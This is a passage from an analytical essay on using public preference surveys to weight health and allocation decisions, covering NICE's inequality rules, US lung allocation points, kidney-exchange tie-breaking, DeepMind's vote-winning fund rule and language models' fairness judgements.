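| Medicine adds | 1,200 | 600 | 1,800 |
| Other care would have added | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Difference | +200 | −400 | −200 |
| Difference with a weight of 6.9 | +1,380 | −400 | +980 |

The medicine fails on an unweighted count but passes on the weighted one. The exact weight matters little, because any weight above 2 gives the same result, and a weight of 2 requires an e of only about 3.9.

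The assumption about who loses other care matters more. If 60% of the loss fell on the poorer group, that group would lose 1,200 QALYs and gain 1,200 from the medicine, while the richer group would have a net loss of 200. No weight on the poorer group's health, however large, could then justify buying the medicine. Who loses care when a health service moves money is a factual question, so a survey of public values cannot answer it.

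### What NICE does with such weights

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new treatments the National Health Service in England should pay for. It lets companies submit an analysis of how a treatment would affect richer and poorer groups, but NICE's *Support document* on these analyses rules out weighting QALYs by social group. The ban explicitly covers weights based on an inequality-aversion parameter.

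NICE knew the research when it made this rule. Its *Health inequalities modular update* (2025), a working group's report, cites a review of 15 studies of the British public. Eleven found support for a more equal distribution of health, two found opposition and two were inconclusive. The working group concluded that people would give up some total health to reduce inequality, but that the values of e were very uncertain. In 2020, an earlier group had accepted that there may be a moral case for valuing treatments more highly if they reduce inequality.

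NICE's committees use their judgement to act on that case. In 2025 a treatment usually counted as good value if it cost less than £20,000 per QALY, and needed increasingly strong justification above £30,000. According to NICE's *Health inequalities modular update consultation* (2025), a committee may accept a higher price if a treatment substantially reduces health inequality, and should expect a lower one if it substantially increases inequality. NICE expects either to happen only in exceptional circumstances.

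NICE committees have seldom considered a health-inequality analysis from a company so far. NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026), a paper for its board, lists two cases in the first fourteen months. One concerned pembrolizumab for cervical cancer, a disease that is more common and kills more people in deprived areas. The committee found several faults in the analysis but accepted that the drug could reduce inequality, and that this could affect the price it was willing to accept. In the other case, the committee expected a drug for bile duct cancer to have a negligible effect on inequality. The method, which economists at York developed, could make a "modest but real difference", according to the University of York's *CHE’s health inequality methods used in NICE technology evaluation* (2025).

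A committee that refuses to use a numerical weight for inequality may still imply one through its decisions. The medicine in the example costs £40 million for 1,800 QALYs, or about £22,200 each. If a committee would normally stop at £20,000 and accepts this price only because of the effect on inequality, it acts as though a QALY for the poorer group were worth at least two for the richer. Another committee might act as though it were worth five without anyone noticing. Some respondents to the consultation worried about this lack of transparency.

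But a committee can consider things that e leaves out. NICE tells committees to take into account what caused an inequality and which social groups it affects. Most people care about the cause of a gap in income, and they may well care about the cause of a gap in health. A fixed weight of 6.9 would apply equally to a disease caused by polluted air and one that people can easily avoid.

### Points for a lung

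The United States uses explicit weights to decide who gets a donated lung. In March 2023, its Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network began giving each patient on the waiting list a score out of 100. Patients can get up to 25 points for how soon they would die without a transplant and up to 25 for how long they are likely to live with one. Patients under 18 get 20 points. The remaining points depend on how hard it is to find the patient a matching organ (15), how efficiently the organ can reach the patient (10), and whether the patient has ever been a living donor (5).

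Before setting these weights, the network ran an exercise that asked participants to compare the goals in pairs and say how much more important one was than the other. If urgency and survival were the only goals and a participant called urgency three times as important, her weights would be 75 and 25. Transplant staff, patients, donor families and other members of the public could take part. Participants were volunteers, and many had a personal or professional connection to transplantation, so the results do not estimate what Americans as a whole think.

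The network's lung committee used the answers as a starting point for the weights. It then looked at simulations of who would get transplants under different weights, asked for public comment, and made the decision itself. This was sensible, because knowing how important a goal is in the abstract does little to help a committee decide how many points to give it. Under the final weights, being a child counts for four-fifths as much as the difference between the least and most urgent patients. A participant who ranked urgency above childhood might or might not accept that trade-off, and she could not have known from comparing the two words that this was the choice.

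Even simulations did not reveal every effect of the points. Within months of the change, patients with blood type O were getting fewer transplants than the network had intended. Once it learned this, the network kept its goals but revised the points for blood type in September 2023.

### Surveys that point elsewhere

Paul Dolan and Aki Tsuchiya published a much higher estimate of e in 2011, about 29. Applied to healthy lives of 74 and 62 years, it makes a small gain for the poorest fifth worth about 169 times as much as the same gain for the richest. But an e from one question cannot simply be moved to another. British questionnaires on social class have also used a narrower gap, between life expectancies of 78 and 73. There, an e of 29 gives

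(78 / 73)^29 ≈ 6.8

which is almost the same weight as an e of 10.95 gives for the wider gap. Respondents may roughly decide that the worse-off group should count several times as much, whatever the size of the gap, and the formula then turns this one attitude into very different values of e. A health authority that copied the 29 and not the question behind it would multiply the weight by about 25.

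A Chinese survey raises doubts about whether people always want to spread health gains widely. Fang, Su and Wu (2025), in *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation*, asked 500 adults to compare programmes for 20-year-old patients. For example, if one programme gave 5 people 20 extra years each, how many people would another have to give 10 extra years each to be equally good? A respondent who cares only about the total would say 10. One who says 30 prefers to concentrate the gains, because she values 100 years shared by 5 people as much as 300 years shared by 30.

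When the first programme gave people 20 years each, 78% of respondents leaned towards concentrating the gains and 4% towards spreading them. When it gave 100 people one year each, 89% leaned towards spreading the gains and 7.2% towards concentrating them. Fang and colleagues put the turning point at 4.6 years and suggest that policymakers could use it to give priority to treatments with very large benefits.

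The survey's format may have produced much of this pattern. Respondents could name up to 200 people in the question about 20 years and up to 100 in the question about one year, while the neutral answer was 10 in both. A person with no firm view who picked a number from the middle of the range would seem to favour concentration in the first case and spreading in the second. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the upper limit influenced the answers, but argue that this does not affect the pattern because they compared each answer only with 10. They also found that respondents tended to choose the larger numbers, which they call a potential bias. Respondents could not say that two programmes were equally good. About half of them answered again two weeks later, and their answers about large gains were unstable.

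Even if the preference is real, it does not contradict the English results. The Chinese respondents chose between large and small gains for patients of the same age, and did not know who was rich or poor. A person can want to save a few young people from an early death and also want the poor to live as long as the rich.

Dutch findings conflict more sharply. Meulman, Rotteveel and colleagues (2026), in *What Value Do Dutch Citizens Place on Health Interventions*, asked 614 adults to choose between pairs of health programmes. Each programme either divided its benefits equally between the richer and poorer halves of the patients or gave one half three-quarters of the benefits. On average, respondents preferred equal gains, strongly disliked programmes that favoured the richer half, and mildly disliked those that favoured the poorer half. Yet in the Dutch survey by Robson and colleagues, 89%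 of participants would give up some total health to reduce inequality.

The two surveys asked about different things. Robson and colleagues told people how long each group could expect to live in good health, so helping the poor more was a way to narrow a gap. The newer survey listed only what each half would gain. The richest fifth of Dutch people can expect about 21 more healthy years than the poorest fifth, and equal gains leave that gap unchanged, although they look fair if the halves are assumed to start level.

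Respondents also disagreed a good deal, which the average does not show. Meulman and colleagues sorted them into four groups. Only one group, 27% of respondents, clearly rejected favouring either half. Another 29% wanted equal gains or more for the poor, 24% cared most about the total, and 20% cared most about keeping insurance premiums down.

If a health authority followed the average public preference, it could leave the poor worse off without benefiting the rich. Suppose one programme gives the richer and poorer halves of the population 5,000 healthy years each, while another, at the same cost, gives the richer half 5,000 and the poorer half 15,000. By Meulman and colleagues' estimates, the extra 10,000 years add 0.221 to the second programme's appeal, but favouring the poor subtracts 0.315, so the average respondent would narrowly prefer the first. Perhaps few respondents worked out what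 each half would get, since only 57% found the choices clear, but an authority that followed the average would still deny poorer patients 10,000 years of healthy life.

### What a health authority should do

Given these problems, the surveys do not support any single weight, so a health authority should not adopt one. It can still use the surveys. For each decision, its analysts can work out how much more a gain for the poor would have to count to change the decision, then compare that threshold with the survey estimates. If the threshold is 2, as in the example of the new medicine, the English estimates all support the same decision, and the authority does not need to know whether the right weight is 2.6 or 6.9. If the threshold is 4, the estimates support different decisions, so the authority has to decide for itself and tell the public which weight it has accepted and why.

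An authority also has to check that a survey asked about the choice the authority faces. The Chinese results bear on whether to give a few people very large benefits, and the English ones on whether to narrow a gap between rich and poor. Neither supports valuing a disabled person's life below anyone else's. Oregon's ratings appeared to support this, but an authority should refuse to use them that way even if every respondent agreed.

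If officials responded to this uncertainty by leaving the public out and counting every QALY equally, they would still be making a moral choice, equivalent to setting e at zero. Few people seem to agree with that choice. Only about a fifth of the Chinese respondents consistently wanted the largest total, and about a quarter of the Dutch respondents put the total first.

Other groups still influence the rules when the public is left out. When NICE consulted on its approach to inequality, 26 organisations and individuals responded. Eleven were companies that sell the treatments NICE assesses, or their trade bodies, and five were voluntary organisations. A random sample of the public has no product to sell and includes people who would never answer a consultation.

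People who live with an illness also know things that officials do not. When Oregon's commission asked people how severe health problems were, those who had experienced a problem thought it less severe than everyone else did. The commission was wrong to average their answers with the rest.

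## Public preferences in automated decisions

Oregon's officials could read their list and move whatever looked wrong. An automated system often makes decisions faster than anyone can read them, so if its designers have misused public preferences, the misuse may affect thousands of people before anyone notices.

Designers who want a machine to follow public preferences usually show people pairs of options and record which one each person picks. They then fit a statistical model that predicts the picks, and program the machine to choose whichever option the model scores highest.

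Many use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a score, p, and predicts that people will pick option i over option j with probability

p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Suppose 65% of people would spare an executive rather than a homeless person, which is within the range of the Moral Machine's results when users had to choose. A model that predicts these choices from scores fits if it gives the executive 65 and the homeless person 35. The scores describe the bias in people's choices, but they become a policy when a machine is set to maximise them. That policy is harsher than the choices it came from, because the machine always picks the higher score and so spares the executive every time, not 65 times in 100. A more accurate model would not help, since it would reproduce the bias more faithfully.

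The scores also measure how much people agree, not how strongly they feel. If 99 people in 100 would allocate a kidney to the patient who has waited a day longer, her score is 99 times the other patient's, even if all 99 think the extra day hardly matters.

### Weights for kidney patients

Some patients who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate one but is not a medical match. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors. Software searches the pool for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney. When several sets tie, the standard program picks one arbitrarily. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tested a way for the public to break these ties.

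They first asked 100 people online which patient attributes a kidney policy morally ought to consider and which it ought to ignore. Age came up most often, 80 times as something to consider and 10 as something to ignore, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Another 289 people then compared fictional patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and general health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). Each person judged all 28 possible pairs of the eight kinds of patient. The table shows five of the eight kinds.

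| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, healthy | 94.0% | 1 |
| 30, rarely drank, had skin cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 70, rarely drank, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30, drank heavily, had skin cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70, drank heavily, had skin cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

One patient of the first kind outweighs four of the second under these scores, because 4 × 0.236 is 0.94, which is less than 1. A program that maximised the total score might therefore save one patient and let four die. The survey questions only compared one patient with one other, so no respondent had asked for that. Freedman and colleagues avoid the problem by having the program first maximise the number of transplants and use the scores only to break ties. When they replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the results hardly changed.

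Using the public's scores to break ties made a large difference to individual patients. In simulations of five years of matching, the standard program found a match for about 62% of patients of every kind. The program that used the scores matched the same share overall, but it matched the kind of patient the public scored highest nearly twice as often as the kind it scored lowest. Most of the difference fell on patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type, so the public's view of heavy drinking mainly affected heavy drinkers in that group.

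The survey does not show why people gave heavy drinkers lower priority. Some may have thought that drinkers deserve a kidney less, and others that a drinker's new kidney would not last. If the second reason is the main one, a doctor's estimate of how long the kidney will last is a better guide than the public's guess. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They would want patients, donors and hospital staff to take part, and the people judging the cases to have expert advice about prognosis.

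### Whether people repeat their answers

A weight taken from one survey is of little use if the same people would answer differently the next day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked 82 people to compare kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated six of the comparisons in every session. People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time in three easy cases, on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time in three contested cases.

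That is less consistent than it sounds, because someone who departs from her usual answer 14% of the time, at random, will give different answers on any two occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the same group, found that people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. The analysis covers only the 404 people, out of 1,410, who passed the attention checks and finished at least three sessions, so the average person is probably less consistent than they were.

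Random mistakes distort a group's total less than one person's answers, because those in opposite directions partly cancel out. This does not help when the public is almost evenly split. In one of the contested cases, one patient would gain 10 years of life and had waited five years for a kidney, while the other would gain 20 years, had waited three and was obese. The first patient got 52.9% of the answers. A different group of 82 people could easily favour the second, and a program that followed the majority would then decide every such case the other way.

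Some of the changes don't look random. About half of the participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues tended to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them. A machine ought to ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those that come from working out what matters, but a record of choices looks the same in both cases. The researchers conclude that designers also need to know people's reasons.

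Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, trained models that correctly predicted about 90% of people's choices between kidney patients. Adding data on how stable the answers were changed a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, and sometimes reduced it. The 90% figure is not very reassuring, because the researchers generated most of the patients at random and many of the comparisons must have been easy. A model can do well on those and still do little better than chance on the contested ones, where people most need a rule.

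### A rule designed to win votes

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind had a machine design a rule for dividing a common fund and asked people to vote on it (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*). They used a game for four players. In each of ten rounds, one player gets 10 coins and the others get equal amounts of between 2 and 10. Players can keep their coins or invest them in the common fund, which grows by 60%, and a rule then divides the fund among them.

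Suppose the three poorer players get 2 coins each and invest both. The table shows how many coins each player would have at the end of a round under three familiar rules, first if the richest player invests all her coins and then if she invests half.

| How the rule divides the fund | Richest, investing all | Each other player | Richest, investing half | Each other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 6.4 | 6.4 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
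| By number of coins invested | 16 | 3.2 | 13 | 3.2 |
| By share of one's own coins invested | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 5.0 |

The last rule treats a player who invests both of her 2 coins like one who invests all 10 of hers, so nobody profits from a lucky start. But under this rule the richest player does better by holding money back, which leaves less for everyone else.

To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they invested and voted. A learning system then tried out rules on these simulated players and adjusted the rules to win more votes. New groups of people played under the learned rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to use for another paid round. The researchers added the new data and repeated the process.

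The final rule won 66.2% of votes against equal division, 60.8% against division by the number of coins each player invested, and 54.5% against division by the share of their own coins each player invested. In the most unequal groups, it got 47.4% against division by share, so it had no clear lead there. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund themselves, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Of the 244 people who tried both the machine's rule and the trained players' divisions, 63.3% preferred the machine's rule. The machine's rule resembles division by share, except that it returns almost nothing to players who invest less than about half of what they have.

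Players were voting on their own pay, so these results show which rule people would rather live under, not which one they think is just. Since the poorer players outnumber the richest by three to one, a system that maximises votes could win them by taking from the richest player. When the researchers trained another system on simulated players who cared only about their own returns, it produced a rule that paid out mainly to the poorer players. Real players in the richest position soon stopped investing, everyone lost money, and 57.2% of people preferred the original rule.

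The power to withhold money, rather than the vote, protected the richest player. Somebody with nothing to withhold would not have that protection. Everyone in the game could afford to invest half their coins, so cutting off players who invested less punished a choice. A government that paid benefits by a similar rule would also cut off people too ill to work, and a majority of healthy voters might be content with that. Koster and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a later review by members of the team, covers the use of machine learning to design auctions and tax policies, where the voters and the people who bear the cost may be quite different groups.

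### Choosing the algorithm and disliking its decisions

People may prefer one rule to others in a vote and still not want a machine to decide. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) had participants earn tokens by luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros in a grid) and talent (a puzzle from an intelligence test). The researchers then paired the participants, each of whom chose whether an uninvolved person or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's earnings. The algorithm was based on people's choices in an earlier study, and was more likely to redistribute in situations where those people had been more likely to do so.

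More than 60% of participants chose the algorithm over a human decision-maker. The share was about as high when the human had no information that could have led to favouritism, so a wish to avoid favouritism does not seem to explain the choice. Once participants saw the results, they were slightly more satisfied with decisions made by a human, whatever the decision was. They tolerated decisions that departed from their own idea of fairness if they could recognise a principle behind them, but reacted very badly to decisions that followed none.

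A system that learns from many people may combine their answers into decisions that follow no principle. Suppose half the public would share out all income equally and the other half would share out only what people won by luck. If a machine settled each source of income separately by copying a randomly chosen person, it would sometimes share out what a woman earned by effort but let her keep what she earned by talent. Neither half would approve, because one would have shared out both and the other neither. Chugunova and Luhan accept that their algorithm could produce decisions that fit no established principle. A majority who choose a machine in advance have therefore not agreed to every decision it makes.

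### Language models and fair division

Language models can answer questions about fairness without a special survey because they have learned from enormous amounts of human writing and from people's ratings of their output. Several studies have measured how closely their answers match people's. In one example from *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025), three objects are worth 45, 20 and 35 to one person, and 35, 40 and 25 to another.

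| First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third object | First object | 35 and 35 | Equal value |
| First object | Second object | 45 and 40 | Neither prefers the other's share |
| First object | Second and third | 45 and 65 | Highest minimum |
| First and third | Second object | 80 and 40 | Largest total |

Hosseini and Khanna gave four models from 2024 ten problems of this type that other researchers had already given to people. People often chose the division with the most equal values. The models rarely chose that division unless it was also free of envy, meaning that neither person preferred the other's share. But when two of the models only had to pick the fairest division from a list, they consistently picked the equal one. The format of the question affected the models' answers, as it does people's.

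Newer models do not match people much better. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models and 150 people the same questions about whether a share was fair, with each person imagining being one of four pirates dividing treasure. In one question, the pirate's share was worth $73 of a total of $236, somewhat more than a quarter. The models' answers matched those of the corresponding person between 55% and 67% of the time, and the most advanced models did no better than smaller ones. Models were generally stricter, calling a share fair almost only when the pirate had no reason to envy another's, whereas people often accepted less.

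It is doubtful that a designer should try to close this gap between people and models. When a swap would have left both pirates at least as well off, people made it less than half the time and models more than 80% of the time. But many people made swaps that left them worse off and helped somebody else, which most models never did. A model that copied people would become more generous but also turn down more swaps that harm nobody. The designer needs a standard that does not come from the data to decide which of these habits to copy.

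It is also unclear which human answer the model should match. People accepted 73% of shares when asked whether the share was acceptable, but kept their share only 31% of the time when asked whether they would like to swap.

A single answer also cannot represent people who disagree. If three in four people accept a share and a model always accepts it, the model's answer matches the most common answer and those of 75% of individuals, but never those of the people who refuse. Han and colleagues trained two models further on people's answers. One improved mainly by copying the most common answer, and the other became much worse on some questions. The researchers think the available data sets are too small to produce better results.

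### What a learned rule can get wrong

If the data are biased, officials may end up enforcing a preference that few people would defend openly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a system will almost certainly cause harm if most of the people who rate its output do not notice some form of discrimination.

Using one rule across many institutions creates a different problem, even if the rule is no more biased than the people it replaces. Suppose three hospitals each independently turn away 35% of the patients who apply for a treatment. A patient who applies to all three has about a 4% chance of being turned away everywhere. If the hospitals all use the same software, that chance rises to 35%. Consistency has some value, since a patient's treatment should not depend on which hospital she tries. But a mistake in a shared rule always falls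 on the same people, and they have nowhere else to go. Han and colleagues raise this worry about language models, which could all refuse the same imperfect but acceptable compromises if they share one strict idea of fairness.

Software can also keep applying people's answers long after they have changed their minds. In 2026, researchers were still comparing language models with choices that visitors to the Moral Machine made in 2016 and 2017. The kidney studies followed people for only a couple of weeks, so they provide little evidence of how much opinions shift over ten years. If people grow used to the inequality around them, software that enforces their old answers may help keep those answers from changing.

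Finally, people can choose only among the options they are given. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, studied how San Francisco assigned children to public schools. From 2011, families ranked as many of the city's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm followed their rankings as far as places allowed. The district hoped this would give all children access to good schools and integrate classrooms. Instead, segregation got worse, and in 2018 the school board voted to redesign the system.

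The algorithm worked as designed. White, well-off parents told the researchers that their peers strongly preferred a handful of schools, which often had more white, well-off pupils. Parents without a car could not use a distant school that had no bus. An advisory council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, but families could rank only schools that already existed. The district gave priority to children from areas with the lowest-performing schools, and most of them got their first choice, yet many still ended up in schools that lacked resources. Even if every family had got its first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated, so satisfying everybody's stated preferences would not have met the district's goals.

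### Preferences as information

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that designers should treat the preferences they collect as information about what matters, not as a system's target. In one of their examples, a company asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can write out copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answer is good evidence that users would enjoy the model, but no evidence that the company may ignore the writers' rights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the writers could have a veto.

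They propose that a system should instead follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. They argue that developers of language models already do something like this. The people who rate a model's answers usually judge them against a standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than say what they want for themselves.

This better describes what a kidney survey can contribute, but the hard choice remains. People who disagree about how much priority the worst-off should have will probably also disagree about the proper standards for a kidney exchange. If they cannot agree, somebody has to hold a vote or make a decision, and then needs a reason why the losers should accept the result. The proposal's advantage is that it reveals the disagreement before anyone builds the system.

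None of this is a reason for designers to leave the public out and ask experts to write the rule, because experts' rules contain values too, and these can be harder to see. Many kidney exchanges already give patients different weights, and according to Freedman and colleagues, a committee often sets them without a clear method. A program that breaks ties arbitrarily also reflects the view that a patient's age and habits should not count. That view may well be right, but it also needs a defence.

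A rule learned from a survey is also easier to inspect than the judgement of a committee. Anyone can read in the table of scores that heavy drinking costs a healthy 30-year-old most of her priority, and object to it. A doctor who quietly favours patients who remind her of herself leaves no such table. So the risk of turning a hidden bias into an explicit weight comes with a benefit, provided that somebody publishes the weights and has the power to change them. (Large neural networks mostly lack this advantage, because their weights do not correspond to anything a patient could recognise.)

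The argument from public trust is weaker. Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can build trust when the people involved have roughly equal power and resources, which San Francisco's families did not. A University of Portsmouth press release about the redistribution experiment, *Ruled by robots research reveals people prefer AI to make decisions*, quotes the view that the right kind of AI could make people more willing to accept policies and pay decisions. That may be true, and it would be valuable if the decisions were fair, but trust in unfair decisions would make the unfairness harder to correct.

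### Barring attributes, asking for rules and allowing appeals

The simplest partial remedy for some of these problems is to bar a system from using certain attributes. Freedman and colleagues used the first stage of their study to filter attributes, keeping one only if more people wanted to count it than to ignore it. Most participants found race unacceptable, so the later survey left it out. But this kind of filter lets the majority decide which forms of discrimination are acceptable, and a more prejudiced public would have kept race in. Some bans have to be in place before anyone asks the public, like the German law that forbids driverless cars from giving people different weight based on personal features.

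Barring a program from using one attribute does little if another can stand in for it. The later kidney surveys told people how many hours a week each patient would be able to work after the transplant. A program that learned from the answers could put many disabled patients at a disadvantage without any record of who was disabled. Designers cannot simply delete everything linked to a barred attribute. The years of life a patient would gain, for example, are closely linked to her age but are also a serious reason to give her the kidney. Designers have to test the rule on realistic cases, see who loses, and decide whether the reason for using the linked information is good enough. In San Francisco, simulations in 2014 showed that giving local children higher priority would make access to good schools less equal, and the district rejected the change.

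Designers can ask people for rules as well as choices. This would have revealed the Moral Machine's status bias, since users who spared executives mostly asked for equal treatment when they could state a rule. Robertson and Salehi suggest that families could say how much they care about distance or language programmes, instead of only ranking schools, and could help decide whether siblings or neighbours should have priority. But stated rules are not necessarily more reliable, because many people abandon a principle once they see what it implies. Respondents should therefore see how their rule would decide some actual cases and be able to change either the rule or their verdicts. If the two still conflict, the public has no settled view, and designers should not claim that it does. Where opinion is split almost evenly, as in the kidney case with 52.9% on one side, a lottery seems fairer than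 a rule that always favours the same kind of patient.

A rule also needs regular review, which is easier if its designers keep their goals separate from the weights, as America's organ network did with its lung scores. A new survey should inform the review but not update the weights automatically. The public may have come to accept the old rule only because it was already in place, and an accountable official should have to explain any change.

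Appeals are harder to arrange. A patient passed over for a kidney because of her drinking cannot dispute that 289 survey respondents tended to prefer someone else. She could answer a stated reason, for instance by showing that she stopped drinking years ago and that her doctors expect the transplant to last. So those who run the system have to give reasons they are prepared to defend as their own, which the survey cannot supply. They have to give these reasons early enough for patients to challenge the weights before the program uses them, because winning an appeal will not recover a kidney that has already gone to someone else.
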